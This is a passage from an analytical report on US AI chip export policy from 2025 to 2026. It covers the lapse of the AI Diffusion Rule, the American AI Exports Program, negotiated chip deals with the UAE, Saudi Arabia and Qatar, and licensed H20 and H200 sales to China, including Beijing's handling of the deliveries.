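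The decision did not require BIS to enforce anything. If BIS had submitted the order, Congress could have passed a resolution to cancel it and prevent BIS from issuing a similar one. The resolution would have needed either President Trump's signature or enough votes in Congress to override his veto.

The law firm Pillsbury explained that exporters still faced a legal risk. Suppose an American company shipped 5,000 H100s to a Brazilian buyer in August 2025 without a licence. The rule still required one because the order exceeded the low-volume limit. The government has five years to bring a case, so it could do so during the next presidential term. The company could argue that it had relied on the press release, and would probably have a good defence. But General Prohibition 10, which BIS had just used against Huawei's chips, could also create problems for anyone who later serviced or resold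 the H100s knowing that the licence was missing. Pillsbury therefore advised exporters to keep checking their transactions against the rule.

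## Export promotion and government-to-government chip deals

In May 2025, BIS announced that it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule and promised a replacement. For the next eighteen months, the administration mostly worked without one. It promoted American AI abroad as a complete package and negotiated large chip sales with Gulf governments one at a time. It also drafted a general rule, but withdrew it after 15 days of review.

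### Dependence on adversaries' AI

*America's AI Action Plan*, which the White House released in July 2025, described a race for "global dominance" in AI in its summary. It aimed to turn the current American lead into "an enduring global alliance" by getting other countries to adopt American AI systems, chips and standards, and to stop adversaries from free-riding on American investment. The plan therefore combined export promotion with stricter enforcement of the chip controls and fewer loopholes in the controls on chip-making equipment.

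On 23 July President Trump turned the promotional half into Executive Order 14320, *Promoting the Export of the American AI Technology Stack* (Federal Register, 2025). In it he sought to reduce "international dependence on AI technologies developed by our adversaries" by deploying American AI around the world.

Trump did not explain how this dependence would do harm. The argument is presumably that a country that builds its public services on one supplier's chips and models will find it expensive to switch. The supplier's government could then threaten to cut off updates, use the systems to spy, or set technical standards that everyone else has to follow. By this reasoning, if most countries will buy AI from someone, each American sale takes a customer away from China for years.

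This resembles Microsoft's argument against the caps, and Huawei's limited supply of chips weakens both in the same way. For a foreign buyer, the argument also applies to American suppliers, as Anthropic's customers discovered in June 2026. Trump objected only to dependence on adversaries, so his concern was about relative power.

To address other dangers, the Action Plan calls for investment in biosecurity, evaluation of the national security risks of frontier models, and research on how models work internally and how to control them. But neither the order nor the programme Commerce built on it required anyone to test what exported models might do. An export package had to include cybersecurity measures and comply with existing export controls.

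CNAS called the new approach markedly different from the Biden administration's reliance on restriction and said it would need sustained diplomatic and commercial work to rebuild America's reputation.

### The American AI Exports Program

Trump gave the Commerce Department 90 days to set up the American AI Exports Program. The department announced the program on the ninetieth day, 21 October 2025, according to the International Trade Administration's *Press Releases* (2025), but did not call for proposals until 1 April 2026.

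Companies apply as a consortium. In its call (Federal Register, 2026), Commerce asked each consortium for a "full-stack" package with five layers: chips and cloud services, data preparation, AI models, cybersecurity, and applications for fields such as healthcare or law. The lead company must be American and have no foreign parent. No member, subcontractor or local partner may come from a "country of concern", a category Congress defined in the 2026 defence authorisation act.

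Commerce also set rules on American content. It presumes that a package passes its content test if US manufacturing accounts for at least 51% of the hardware's value. A package built around chips from Taiwan might well fall below that threshold, but Commerce can still accept it. Americans must own at least 51% of the company that owns the AI model, unless the model has open weights and an American company deploys and supports it. A consortium could therefore build on a French open model, though it could not use a Chinese one.

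In exceptional cases, a foreign company may supply the main hardware or the model for a package sold in its own country. Commerce calls such a company a "National Champion Enterprise". This lets a government that wants its own AI industry buy the rest of the package from American companies.

US representatives offer foreign buyers the approved packages, which officials call a "menu" on the American AI Exports Program website. An approved consortium can also get faster reviews of its export licence applications and referrals to federal lenders. Pillsbury cites ExportAI, which the US Export-Import Bank started in May 2026, as an example. Trump's order lists other possible support, including loan guarantees, equity investments and political risk insurance. Commerce does not guarantee any of this support, and approval is not an export licence.

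The programme therefore did not change the chip controls. A consortium selling advanced chips to Saudi Arabia still needed a licence, although BIS might consider its application sooner. BIS was not enforcing a licence requirement for most buyers in Poland, so priority in the licensing queue had little value there.

The International Trade Administration (2026) reported on 6 July that it had received 78 applications. On 16 November Commerce approved 33 consortia led by 19 companies. The Free Press Journal's *Microsoft, IBM, Snowflake Among Firms Led By Indian American CEOs* (2026) names Microsoft, IBM, Palo Alto Networks and Snowflake among the lead companies. By then Commerce had renamed the scheme the American SI Exports Program, where "SI" stands for "super intelligence". From 30 November companies could also apply as "on-demand" consortia, which form for a single deal and supply only the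 layers that deal needs.

In *It's Not too Late to Fix the AI Exports Program*, Winter-Levy and Tawil (2026) urge the administration to use the programme as economic statecraft rather than to approve deals that companies would pursue anyway. The Salesforce package described in *Salesforce joins the American SI Exports list of 33 consortia* (Stan, 2026) may illustrate their concern. It combines the company's business software, data tools and AI agents, running on its own cloud, and Salesforce says its technology already supports government work in more than 30 countries.

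In its call for proposals, Commerce said that a package would generally have a stronger case if American involvement could sway a buyer choosing between American technology and technology from a country of concern. Commerce did not require this, and it could approve packages for any foreign market. It used no scoring formula and set no limit on the number of packages it would approve.

### Chip agreements with the Gulf states

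Gulf buyers had needed licences for advanced chips since 2023, so their governments had reason to negotiate with Washington even after BIS dropped the caps. In May 2025 the United States and the United Arab Emirates (UAE) agreed to cooperate on AI and semiconductors. Reuters reported at the time that a preliminary agreement would let the UAE import 500,000 of Nvidia's most advanced chips a year, a fifth of them for G42, the country's main AI company.

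The first large licences for Gulf companies were much smaller. On 19 November 2025 Commerce authorised G42 and Humain, a company backed by the Saudi state, to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300s each. The GB300's predecessor, the GB200, has a TPP of about 40,000. If the GB300's TPP is at least as high, each company's quota came to at least 1.4 billion TPP, nearly twice the AI Diffusion Rule's basic country allocation of 790 million. On the training assumptions used earlier, 35,000 of these chips could perform 10²⁶ operations in about a month.

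Tom's Hardware's *US gov't revokes controversial AI hardware export rule* says the licences for Nvidia and Cerebras, another American maker of AI chips, also reportedly required Saudi Arabia and the UAE to invest a dollar in the United States for every dollar they spent on AI infrastructure at home. On the day of the November licences, the International Trade Administration announced $20 billion in commercial deals with Saudi Arabia.

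Matching investment affects where computing power is located. If Humain spends $5 billion on a data centre in Riyadh and the same amount on one in Texas, and a dollar buys about the same in each place, about half of the new capacity will be in the United States. This resembles the AI Diffusion Rule's requirement that American companies with a universal authorisation keep at least half of their advanced computing power at home. Both conditions help preserve an American lead, but they don't make it harder to steal chips in Riyadh or to rent them to a military customer.

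Officials have disclosed little about the security conditions in these agreements. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Commerce Department Announces SI Partnership Deal with Qatar* (2026), a press release of 23 November, says that the Qatari agreement has "rigorous security requirements", like earlier agreements in the region. The requirements cover physical access to the chips, remote access and customer checks, and BIS will monitor compliance. Unlike the AI Diffusion Rule, the press release does not specify what a data centre must do to meet them.

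The Qatari agreement has clearer numbers. Commerce will authorise up to 300,000 advanced chips through 2028, with up to 100,000 for QAI, Qatar's national AI company, and up to 200,000 for data centres that American companies operate there. Even if every chip were only an H100, the full 300,000 would total about 4.7 billion TPP, six times the basic country allocation.

That comparison makes the agreement look looser than it was, because the old rule had more generous routes for companies that BIS had vetted. If QAI's chips are GB200s, its share comes to 4 billion TPP, less than the 5.064 billion that one company could have reached under a national authorisation in 2027. The American companies' share would have been harder to fit within the old limits. Each company could place only 7% of its computing power in one middle-tier country, so companies placing 200,000 chips in Qatar would have needed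 to own about 2.9 million between them.

Commerce also set Qatar's quota as a number of chips rather than an amount of total processing performance (TPP), so if chips keep improving, Qatar can get far more computing power from the same quota by waiting for later models.

### The draft rule of February 2026

The administration tried once to turn these bargains into a general rule. On 26 February 2026, BIS sent a rule called "AI Action Plan Implementation" to the White House office that reviews regulations and withdrew it on 13 March, according to Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026). BIS had said in the government's regulatory agenda it would rescind parts of the AI Diffusion Rule and create "a more streamlined framework" for sending American AI abroad.

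BIS did not publish the draft, so this description relies on press reports, chiefly a Reuters report that Tom's Hardware summarised. A US official told Reuters that the proposal had never got beyond an early stage. The requirements would reportedly have depended on how many GB300s a buyer planned to install. The conversions below use the GB200's performance, which is equal to or slightly below the GB300's.

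| Planned installation | Reported requirements | H100s with the same TPP | Time to perform 10²⁶ operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 1,000 GB300s | Fast approval | Up to 2,500 | About three years at the limit |
| More than 1,000, up to about 200,000 | Pre-authorisation from Commerce before the licence application, disclosure of the operator's business and use of the site, inspections by US officials | 2,500 to 505,000 | From about three years down to six days |
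| About 200,000 or more for one organisation in one country | Negotiation with the US government, security assurances between governments, investment in American AI infrastructure | 505,000 or more | Six days or less |

The middle group ranged from modest research clusters to sites large enough to train frontier models in weeks. All of these operators would have had to admit US inspectors, who could check in person whether the chips were still there. Inspections verify this better than the self-certification that small buyers would have used under the AI Diffusion Rule, and arguably better than the rule's annual outside assessments for approved data centres.

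For the largest projects, the draft would have replaced a fixed limit with negotiated conditions. An organisation with 200,000 GB300s would have had about 8 billion TPP, well above the final limit under the old national authorisation. Under the draft, it could have obtained those chips if its government gave the assurances and the operator invested in the United States.

Dollar-for-dollar matching would double the money buyers had to raise. Tom's Hardware said this would effectively double their costs, but the second half would buy an asset, such as a data centre that could earn revenue. The added cost would be the difference between what that investment earned and what the money could have earned elsewhere. For a sovereign wealth fund that already wanted American assets, the difference might be small. A European university or a telephone company in Sarovia, the invented middle-tier country,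 might be unable to raise the money at all, though few such buyers would want 200,000 chips. Reuters' account, as summarised, does not establish that the draft would have set the ratio at one to one.

BIS gave no public reason for the withdrawal. Tom's Hardware inferred that officials disagreed about how to balance security against wider American influence in the AI market, which is plausible.

### Easier terms for the UAE in July 2026

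Four months later, on 10 July 2026, BIS removed the UAE from Country Groups D:3 and D:4, which restrict exports related to chemical and biological weapons and to missiles, and added it to A:5, a group of close partners. Semafor's *UAE wins access to US AI chips and other advanced technology* notes that no other Middle Eastern state, including Israel and Saudi Arabia, has the resulting privileges.

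BIS did not open the UAE to every chip buyer. In *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (Federal Register, 2026), it kept the licence requirement but let three groups buy advanced chips without a licence:

- UAE government agencies, including the armed forces but excluding state-owned companies and contractors.
- G42 and another Emirati AI company, Core42, until 6 April 2027. To keep the privilege after that, they have to become American companies or get new approval.
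- Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI, along with their subsidiaries.

BIS set no numerical limit on their purchases. Other companies can apply to join the list, and the Secretary of Commerce has 30 days to decide after consulting the Secretary of State and the president's national security adviser. BIS said the decision would depend on US interests and the applicant's compliance record. The general bans on military-intelligence and weapons uses still apply to all listed companies.

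Since May 2025, BIS had enforced chip licence requirements only for certain country groups and for companies from arms-embargoed countries. The UAE's move to A:5 took it outside those groups, so BIS announced that it would keep enforcing the requirement there for the most advanced chips. It cited the worldwide licence requirement from the AI Diffusion Rule. The requirement for weaker chips had never been worldwide, so BIS had to add the UAE to the regulation by name. BIS could say that it was only continuing an older control on the UAE, but it was relying on part of a rule that it later said had never been enforced.

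BIS justified the upgrade by citing the UAE's status as a major defence partner and its help in Operation Epic Fury, the US-Israeli strikes on Iran that began in February (Freifeld, 2026, *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips and military equipment*). It also noted that the UAE was the largest US trading partner in the Middle East and had invested over $1 trillion in the United States. On the risk of diversion, it praised the country's export controls and said a BIS officer was stationed there.

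That last reason is the most relevant to chip security. BIS acknowledged that smugglers might try to exploit the UAE's dense transport links and its new status. A good wartime ally can still be a transit point for chips smuggled to China. The praise for Emirati controls is relevant evidence, but BIS published no figures on smuggling or inspections to support it.

The upgrade fits a trend that Miller & Chevalier saw in the preceding period, in which the government increasingly used export controls as a foreign policy tool and not mainly for national security. In January 2025 BIS listed military AI among the dangers that justified the caps, but in July 2026 it let the UAE's armed forces receive chips without licences because they were on America's side. A state under an arms embargo might reasonably conclude that both policies were about the balance of military power.

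After the upgrade, approved American companies no longer had to wait for licences that could take months. BIS expected the change to reduce licence applications by about 50 a year and save $950 in paperwork. Industry analysts quoted in the Hindustan Times' *U.A.E. Rewarded With Coveted AI Chips for Supporting U.S. War in Iran* thought the extra access to chips could be worth billions of dollars.

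The same article describes a possible conflict of interest. Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed Al Nahyan, the UAE's national security adviser, controls G42 and led the campaign for chips. Four days before Trump's second inauguration, he and others agreed to pay $500 million for 49% of World Liberty Financial, a cryptocurrency company that Trump's family had recently started. Democrats called this a major conflict of interest, and the White House denied that there was one. The investment does not by itself prove influence over the chip decisions, which also had diplomatic and commercial motives. But outsiders could more easily judge whether it played a part if Commerce had set a standard in advance and the UAE had visibly met it.

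BIS kept the basic arrangement in its November 2026 rule on remote access. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) explains that chips bound for the UAE still need a licence unless the transaction involves only preapproved companies and agencies.

### Negotiated terms and published caps

Washington could bargain with the Gulf governments because it still required licences for chip exports there. It had given up that advantage in most of the former middle tier when it stopped enforcing the AI Diffusion Rule. In early 2026, a Brazilian company could generally buy GB300s without investing in America or admitting an inspector. The withdrawn draft would have restored some bargaining power outside the Gulf. BIS later required licences again for Brazil and four other countries, for reasons related to remote access.

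A published cap gives officials less room to bargain, because every country in the tier can see what the others are allowed. When officials negotiate with each government separately, they can ask for what it can best provide, such as money from Saudi Arabia or military help from the UAE. They can also grant access in stages. For example, G42's nine-month approval gives its owners a deadline for bringing in American shareholders, which they reportedly plan to do anyway.

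But partners also learn what Washington wants. According to the Hindustan Times, Emirati officials approached the White House after the Iran war began and pointed out that India had received better trade terms after becoming a major defence partner. Earlier requests had failed, but this one succeeded. If military support can secure chip access, Washington may find it awkward to withdraw that access over smuggling while it still needs the support.

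Negotiated terms can be quite predictable for a government with a signed agreement. Qatar knows its quota through 2028, a year beyond the last allocations in the AI Diffusion Rule. Other governments have less certainty. Suppose that BIS brought Sarovia under the licence requirement in 2026. Under the old rule, the Sarovian telephone company that wanted 20,000 H100s could have worked out that its order fitted the country's allocation and would probably get a licence. Under a system of negotiated deals, its government would first have to find out what the US government wanted in return. Without a large investment fund or military value to the United States, Sarovia might have little to offer.

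Supporters of published rules also have the better argument on security conditions, at least as far as outsiders can tell. Under the AI Diffusion Rule, a rival company, a journalist or Congress could have compared an approved data centre with the published standard. The Gulf terms are secret but not necessarily weak. An agreement can address a weakness at a particular site, and keeping details of guards and networks secret may help prevent theft. Commerce could still publish the general standard while withholding site details. It could also report how many inspections BIS carried out and how often it found chips missing.

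The draft rule might have combined the two methods, with BIS publishing the steps for ordinary buyers, inspecting the larger sites, and negotiating only over a few enormous projects. That would have made the rules more predictable for most buyers while preserving bargaining power over the richest ones. How well it worked would have depended on details missing from the press accounts, especially the security standard, the treatment of allies, and the number of inspectors BIS could send.

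Defenders of the deals can argue that they keep wealthy partners on American technology while those partners are choosing how to build. A Gulf state that could buy nothing from America would have more reason to finance alternatives, even if Huawei could not meet its needs yet. The Qatari agreement fits this argument well because two-thirds of the chips will go to data centres that American companies run, and Washington can fine those companies or cut off their supplies if they serve forbidden customers. The argument is weaker for sales to national companies, where the partner controls the chips once they arrive.

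Critics answer that Washington has traded security for investment. When the administration first allowed chip exports to the UAE, advocates of a tougher line on China argued that the shipments could hurt America in the AI race. Reported matching investment gives them more reason for suspicion, because a buyer's spending in Texas does not show that its data centre in Abu Dhabi is secure. The UAE's July upgrade is less one-sided than the critics suggest, since BIS kept the licence requirement for companies it had not approved and put an expiry date on G42's privileges. Stronger evidence against this criticism would be a case in which Washington refused a rich partner on security grounds, or approved a large sale to a secure country that had little to offer in return.

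## Licensed chip sales to China

The Trump administration bargained over chips with China as well as with US partners. Between April 2025 and January 2026, it stopped sales of one Nvidia chip, allowed them again, and then approved sales of a much more powerful one. Few of the approved chips reached Chinese data centres, largely because the Chinese government held them back.

### The H20 restriction and its reversal

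Nvidia designed the H20 to comply with the 2023 controls and sold it to Chinese companies without licences until April 2025, when the administration began to require them, which stopped the sales. Nvidia put its lost revenue at $15 billion, according to BusinessLIVE's *Chinese companies hasten to order Nvidia’s sought-after AI chips* (2025), and its rival AMD expected to lose $1.5 billion because it could no longer sell its MI308 chip in China.

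On 14 July Nvidia announced that officials had promised to grant licences after all. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, had met President Trump the week before, and the US and China were observing a truce that required China to export more rare-earth minerals. American negotiators had insisted that the H20 was not up for discussion, but Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent now called the restriction "a negotiating chip that we used in Geneva and in London", as Hawkins reported in *Nvidia, AMD to restart AI chip sales to China* (2025). His remark makes it hard to read the restriction purely as a judgement about danger. The H20's capabilities had not changed since April, so officials either thought it posed little risk or thought the minerals were worth the risk.

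In August the administration added a condition that Nvidia and AMD give the government 15% of the proceeds from sales to approved Chinese buyers. BIS was slow to issue the licences, and Malay Mail's *US government turmoil stalls thousands of export approvals, sources say* (2025) cites an official who called the agency's backlog the longest in more than three decades. By late August a few Chinese customers had licences, but Nvidia had recorded no H20 revenue from China that quarter. According to Fortune (2025), Nvidia's finance chief, Colette Kress, said the government had not published a regulation codifying the 15% payment.

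Chinese officials were meanwhile discouraging companies from buying the H20. Nvidia's sales of the chip in the following quarter were about $50 million, according to Asianet Newsable's *Can Nvidia Really Reboot China Sales With Its H200 Export Pivot?* (2025). The company had earned $17.1 billion in China in 2024. A 15 per cent share of the quarter's H20 sales would be about $7.5 million.

In December 2025, some weeks after meeting President Xi Jinping, Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved Chinese customers, this time with 25% of the sales going to the US government. According to Asia Financial's *US Begins Reviewing Licences For Sale of H200 Chips to China*, the Commerce Department sent the applications to the Departments of State, Energy and Defense, which had 30 days to comment, but Trump would make the final decision.

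### What the H200 adds to the H20

The H200 has almost seven times the TPP of the H20 but only a fifth more memory bandwidth, the rate at which a chip can read data from its memory. The bandwidths below are the makers' published figures.

| Chip | TPP | Memory bandwidth, gigabytes a second |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H20 | about 2,370 | 4,000 |
| Nvidia H200 | 15,832 | 4,800 |
| AMD MI325X | about 20,900 | 6,000 |
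| *Limits in the January 2026 rule* | *below 21,000* | *below 6,500* |
| Nvidia GB200 (Blackwell generation) | 40,000 | 8,000 |

Bandwidth matters most when a finished model answers questions. To produce each word for a single user, a chip has to read all the model's weights once. If the weights total 70 gigabytes, an H20 can read them about 57 times a second, an H200 about 69 times and a GB200 about 114 times. Companies serve many users at once, which makes better use of a chip's arithmetic capacity, but the H20 was still a strong chip for this work.

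Training speed, by contrast, usually depends on how fast a chip does arithmetic, because the chip applies the same weights to many examples at a time. For training, the H200 is up to seven times as fast as the H20, so the December decision mattered most for Chinese companies that wanted to train large models. Business Day's *Alibaba and ByteDance move to secure Nvidia’s H200 chips* (2025) reports that people in the industry thought Chinese chips could not match the H200 for training and were better suited to running finished models.

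The H200 belongs to Nvidia's Hopper generation, which was still doing much of the world's frontier AI work when Trump made his decision. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank cited by Asianet Newsable, found that 18 of the 20 most powerful publicly documented clusters in December 2025, including the top seven, mainly used Hopper chips. Officials and reporters often called the H200 an older chip, and by late 2026 it was two generations behind Rubin, Nvidia's newest line.

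In July 2025 John Moolenaar, the Republican chairman of the House committee on China, had already suggested another way to set the limit. He wrote to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick that officials should compare the H20 with the best chip China could make in quantity, instead of with the best American chip. He wanted a limit that stayed just above the Chinese level and moved with it, according to Tom's Hardware's *U.S. legislators criticize decision to resume Nvidia H20 GPU shipments to China*. The H20's TPP was far below that of Huawei's Ascend 910C, which is about 12,480, but Moolenaar objected to the H20's memory, which he said was much better than anything Huawei could offer. The H200 exceeds the 910C's TPP by about 27%, so a limit just above the Chinese level might have excluded it too.

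### The rule of 15 January 2026

BIS wrote Trump's decision into the regulations five weeks later. Under the new policy, it reviews licence applications case by case for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second. BIS names two such chips in the rule, the H200 and the MI325X, which is only just under the TPP limit. Blackwell chips exceed both limits, so BIS still presumes that it will refuse licences for them.

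The policy covers only shipments from the United States to users in China and Macau. BIS kept the presumption of denial for shipments from anywhere else, to the other arms-embargoed countries, or to Chinese companies' data centres abroad. Alibaba could therefore hope to get a licence for H200s in Hangzhou, but not in Malaysia. TSMC makes the H200 in Taiwan, so Nvidia has to bring the chips to the United States before sending them to China under the policy.

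**The volume limit.** For each product, the exporter must show that

$$\text{TPP exported to China and Macau} \le 0.5 \times \text{TPP shipped to customers in the United States}$$

Both totals are cumulative, and the American total runs from the product's launch to the date of the application. BIS explains the limit in numbers of chips, while the regulation sets it in TPP, but the result is the same for a single model. If Nvidia had shipped a million H200s to American customers, it could send up to 500,000 to China.

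The limit rules out the H20 strategy of designing a chip only for China, at least for chips in the controlled class. Such a chip has no American customers, so its limit, half the American total, would be zero. The limit also tightens in practice as a chip ages, because American customers move to newer models and their total stops growing.

**Supply certificates.** The exporter must certify that sales to China will not delay any American customer's order for advanced chips, and that foundries will not divert capacity from chips of similar or better quality for American users. Nvidia could easily certify this for chips in stock, but it is harder to certify for new production. Business Standard's *Nvidia aims to begin H200 chip shipments to China by mid-February* (2025) reports that Nvidia told Chinese clients in December it would add capacity to make more H200s. The H200 is made on the same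 TSMC 4-nanometre process as Nvidia's Blackwell chips, so unless TSMC had spare capacity, a production line making H200s for China could have been making Blackwells for Americans.

The exporter certifies that the chips are not for military, intelligence or weapons uses. It also describes the buyer's physical security and customer checks, and lists any remote users from China and seven other countries, including Russia and Iran. Under a further condition that received little attention, buyers that rent out computing power may not transfer model weights trained on the chips to anyone the licence application did not disclose, unless BIS agrees. Because anyone can download published weights, this condition, read literally, would stop a cloud company such as Alibaba from publishing a model's weights after training it on licensed H200s, though BIS did not discuss that case.

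An independent laboratory headquartered in the United States must test every shipment inside the country, though it may test a sample instead of every chip. It checks that the chips' total processing performance (TPP), memory bandwidth, memory capacity and speed of connections to other chips do not exceed the figures in the license application. This guards against exporters sending more capable chips than BIS approved.

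The laboratory's work ends before the chips leave the country. To learn what happens afterwards, BIS relies heavily on information that the Chinese buyer gives the exporter. BIS promises to check the certificates routinely by "any methods it deems appropriate", but does not say how it would do that inside a Chinese data centre.

### The separate 25% tariff

The government takes its 25% share as an import tariff. BIS's January rule does not mention the charge, although some press accounts place it there. According to Tom's Hardware's *The Nvidia H200 export saga, as it happened*, the government collects the tariff when the chips enter the United States on their way from Taiwan to China. The testing requirement and the restriction to shipments from the United States mean the chips must pass through US customs, where the tariff applies. The US Constitution forbids taxes on exports, which may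 explain why the administration did not charge Nvidia for the licence.

A tariff does nothing to prevent military use of the chips. It might reduce demand by raising the price, but Chinese buyers were soon paying much more than the official price through intermediaries. The tariff also gives the government a financial reason to approve sales. Trump described the bargain that way, saying that the United States was getting "25% of the chips, in terms of the dollar value" (quoted in Esposito and Sergi, *Technology Restrictions Have Become a Central Instrument of Economic Statecraft*, 2026).

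### Approvals, sales and deliveries

On 19 November 2026 Brian Mast, the Republican chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, published licensing data that BIS normally keeps confidential. Nvidia and AMD had asked to send 3,444,160 chips to Chinese companies. By 11 May BIS had approved 21 applications covering 879,868 chips, about a quarter of the total, according to HeadTopics' *US-Exportgenehmigungen* (2026). All were H200s or MI325Xs.

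If every approved chip had only an H200's TPP, their combined TPP would be about 13.9 billion, nearly 18 times the country allocation that the AI Diffusion Rule would have given Poland or India for three years. The approved chips would all fit under the 50% limit only if American customers had received about 1.76 million chips of the two models.

BIS refused much of what Chinese firms requested. Eastland and Ford report in *US approved AI chip sales for China firms, including Tencent, Alibaba* that Alibaba asked for about 950,000 chips and got 75,000. Mathur's *Nvidia and AMD cleared for massive AI chip exports to China* (2026) lists several approvals for the same number, including Nvidia's and AMD's sales to ByteDance, the owner of TikTok. BIS may have capped what one supplier could sell to one buyer at 75,000 chips. HeadTopics also reports that BIS rejected requests from ByteDance and Alibaba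 for more than 1.1 million chips in Malaysia, Indonesia and Thailand, as expected under the January rule.

The approvals for Tencent, Alibaba, Baidu and the carmaker BYD caused the most anger because the Pentagon lists all four companies as linked to China's military. These approvals cover 272,000 chips, 31% of the total. Chris McGuire, a former official on President Biden's National Security Council, called that share "astonishing" and doubted that Commerce had done a serious security review, according to Outlook India's *US Approved 879,000 AI Chips To China* (2026).

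The timing weakens his complaint somewhat. Only Tencent, with 150,000 chips, was on the list when BIS approved the licences. The Pentagon had added the other three in February but then withdrawn that version, and it did not name them again until June. The list also does not forbid exports. Still, BIS could have taken the February version as a warning, and it approved Tencent's full request even though Tencent was already on the list.

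An approval only allows a sale, and for months no sales followed. Most figures for what happened next come from unnamed people quoted in the press.

| Date in 2026 | What had happened |
|---|---|
| May | About ten Chinese companies had clearance to buy H200s, and none had received any |
| July | Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress that very few chips had shipped |
| August | ByteDance and Tencent had each received about 10,000 |
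| Early November | Several large internet companies had about 10,000 each, and about 600,000 H200s were in storage in Hong Kong |
| 17 November | Nvidia reported $2.4 billion of licensed sales for the quarter to 25 October and said it had stopped shipping |

China's planning agency had to approve each purchase, and it directed buyers to keep most of their allowance in Hong Kong, according to Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China, ByteDance and Tencent take deliveries*. Hong Kong lacks the electricity to run so many chips. BIS treats the city as part of China, so chips held there have already reached China under US law, and Beijing kept them from going on to the mainland.

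The difference between the number of chips approved and the number delivered is large enough to change what a company can do. Under the training assumptions used earlier, the 75,000 chips that BIS approved for Alibaba could perform 10²⁶ operations in about 39 days. A company with 10,000 chips would need more than nine months for the same work.

The number of chips sold is uncertain because Nvidia's sales figure covers all licensed Hopper products, and the company did not say how much of it came from the H200. The $2.4 billion would buy about 102,000 chips at $23,500 each, roughly what Anthropic had estimated for an H100, or 64,000 at $37,500, about what buyers in China paid for an H200 as part of a server in late 2025. Both numbers are far below 600,000, so most of the chips in Hong Kong were probably unsold. The sales made up 2.2% of Nvidia's data-centre revenue for the quarter, and the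 tariff on them would have been at most about $600 million.

Kress, by then interim chief executive, did not explain why Nvidia had stopped shipping or whether the halt was permanent. Huang had resigned the week before in a scandal connected to a chip-smuggling investigation, and he returned on 23 November. Jacob Feldgoise, a researcher at Georgetown University, pointed out that China had largely refused deliveries before Nvidia ended them, according to The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026). The halt may therefore have lost Nvidia few sales that Beijing would have allowed.

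### Dependence or added computing power

David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI, led the officials who defended the sales. They argued that Chinese companies would buy Nvidia chips if they could, and that each purchase would take revenue and experience away from Huawei. They also argued that Chinese developers would keep writing for CUDA, the software that runs on Nvidia's chips, and would find it harder to switch away from it. Financial Express (2026) reported that Kessler defended the January rule by saying that controlled sales would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem".

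McGuire took the opposing view in December 2025, calling advanced chips "the one thing holding China back in AI". Matt Pottinger, a deputy national security adviser in Trump's first term, told Congress that H200s would help China with nuclear weapons design, cyber warfare, autonomous drones and surveillance.

The two sides disagree about what a Chinese company would do without the American chip. Let $M$ be the computing power that China imports and $d$ the fraction of it that replaces Chinese chips the buyers would otherwise have bought. Then

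$$\text{computing power added} = (1-d)M, \qquad \text{sales lost by Chinese chip makers} = dM$$

If $d$ is close to 1, Huawei loses the business and China's total computing power hardly changes, as Sacks would hope. If $d$ is close to 0, China gains nearly all of the imported computing power and Huawei loses almost nothing. The full benefit to the United States that supporters promise and the full harm that critics fear therefore can't both occur.

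In the short run, $d$ is probably low, because Chinese buyers wanted far more chips than they could get. Huawei can lose a sale only if it has a chip to sell, so during a shortage an extra H200 mostly adds to China's supply. By the end of October 2026, sellers in mainland China were asking more than 6 million yuan (about $900,000) for a server with eight H200s, roughly three times the price a year earlier, according to CNA's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval*.

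The approved exports were also large compared with Chinese production. Moolenaar had contrasted about 200,000 Huawei processors expected in 2025 with 14 million AI processors that American companies planned to deploy. His Huawei estimate looks too low. Townhall's *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (2026), an opinion piece by a former congressman who opposes new controls, gives a later figure of 572,000 for the first half of 2026. Even if all of those chips matched the Ascend 910C, they would total 7.1 billion TPP, about half of what China would have received if every export BIS had approved by May had been delivered.

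Sacks's argument is stronger over several years. Huawei's output was rising, but a Chinese chip maker that can meet demand in 2029 will find it harder to win customers whose engineers have spent the intervening years on CUDA. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent already showed a strong preference for Nvidia by ordering more than 3 million of its RTX Pro 5500 graphics cards, a weaker product that complies with the controls, at a combined list price above $35 billion. Their orders support Sacks's view of what buyers want, but also suggest that the United States could keep these companies on CUDA without selling them H200s.

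### What Beijing's restrictions show

Chinese officials seem to have accepted Sacks's premise that American chips threaten China's domestic suppliers, and to have acted on it. Without that threat, they would have had little economic reason to keep out 600,000 of the chips while Chinese companies paid triple the old price. In late 2025, they considered requiring companies to buy Chinese chips in a set ratio to H200s.

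By July 2026 Chinese officials had a narrower plan, according to CNA's summary of a report by The Information. Companies could buy limited numbers of H200s for training, perhaps fewer than 200,000 in all, and should use Chinese chips to run finished models. This is close to the worst outcome for Sacks's argument, because China would get American chips for training, which its own chips did badly, and keep the rest of the market for Huawei. The plan does confirm that Chinese developers depended on Nvidia for training, but they already did before Trump approved the H200, and Beijing was working to reduce that dependence.

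Models that Chinese companies have published provide more evidence of that dependence. The Indian Express' *Nvidia stops shipping AI chips to China as pressure mounts* describes a study that found numerical patterns in the weights of leading Chinese open models, which suggested that their developers had trained them on Blackwell chips. If the study is right, some of China's best developers relied on American hardware that the United States has never allowed to be sold to China.

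China's dependence on American chips is useful to the United States only if Washington can threaten to withhold something. Chips keep working after they are sold, so Washington could threaten to stop future sales, repairs and software updates but could not take back the computing power. The threat also weakens with use, because the H20 restriction of April 2025 and its reversal three months later gave Beijing good reason to treat American supply as temporary.

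Beijing's refusals are also a problem for critics of the sales, who expected the H200s to transform China's AI industry, because the chips mostly sat in warehouses. But the critics were judging a decision to permit up to 879,868 chips, and BIS could not have known how many Beijing would admit. If China had begun admitting them freely in June 2026, most of the approved chips might have been running by the end of the year.

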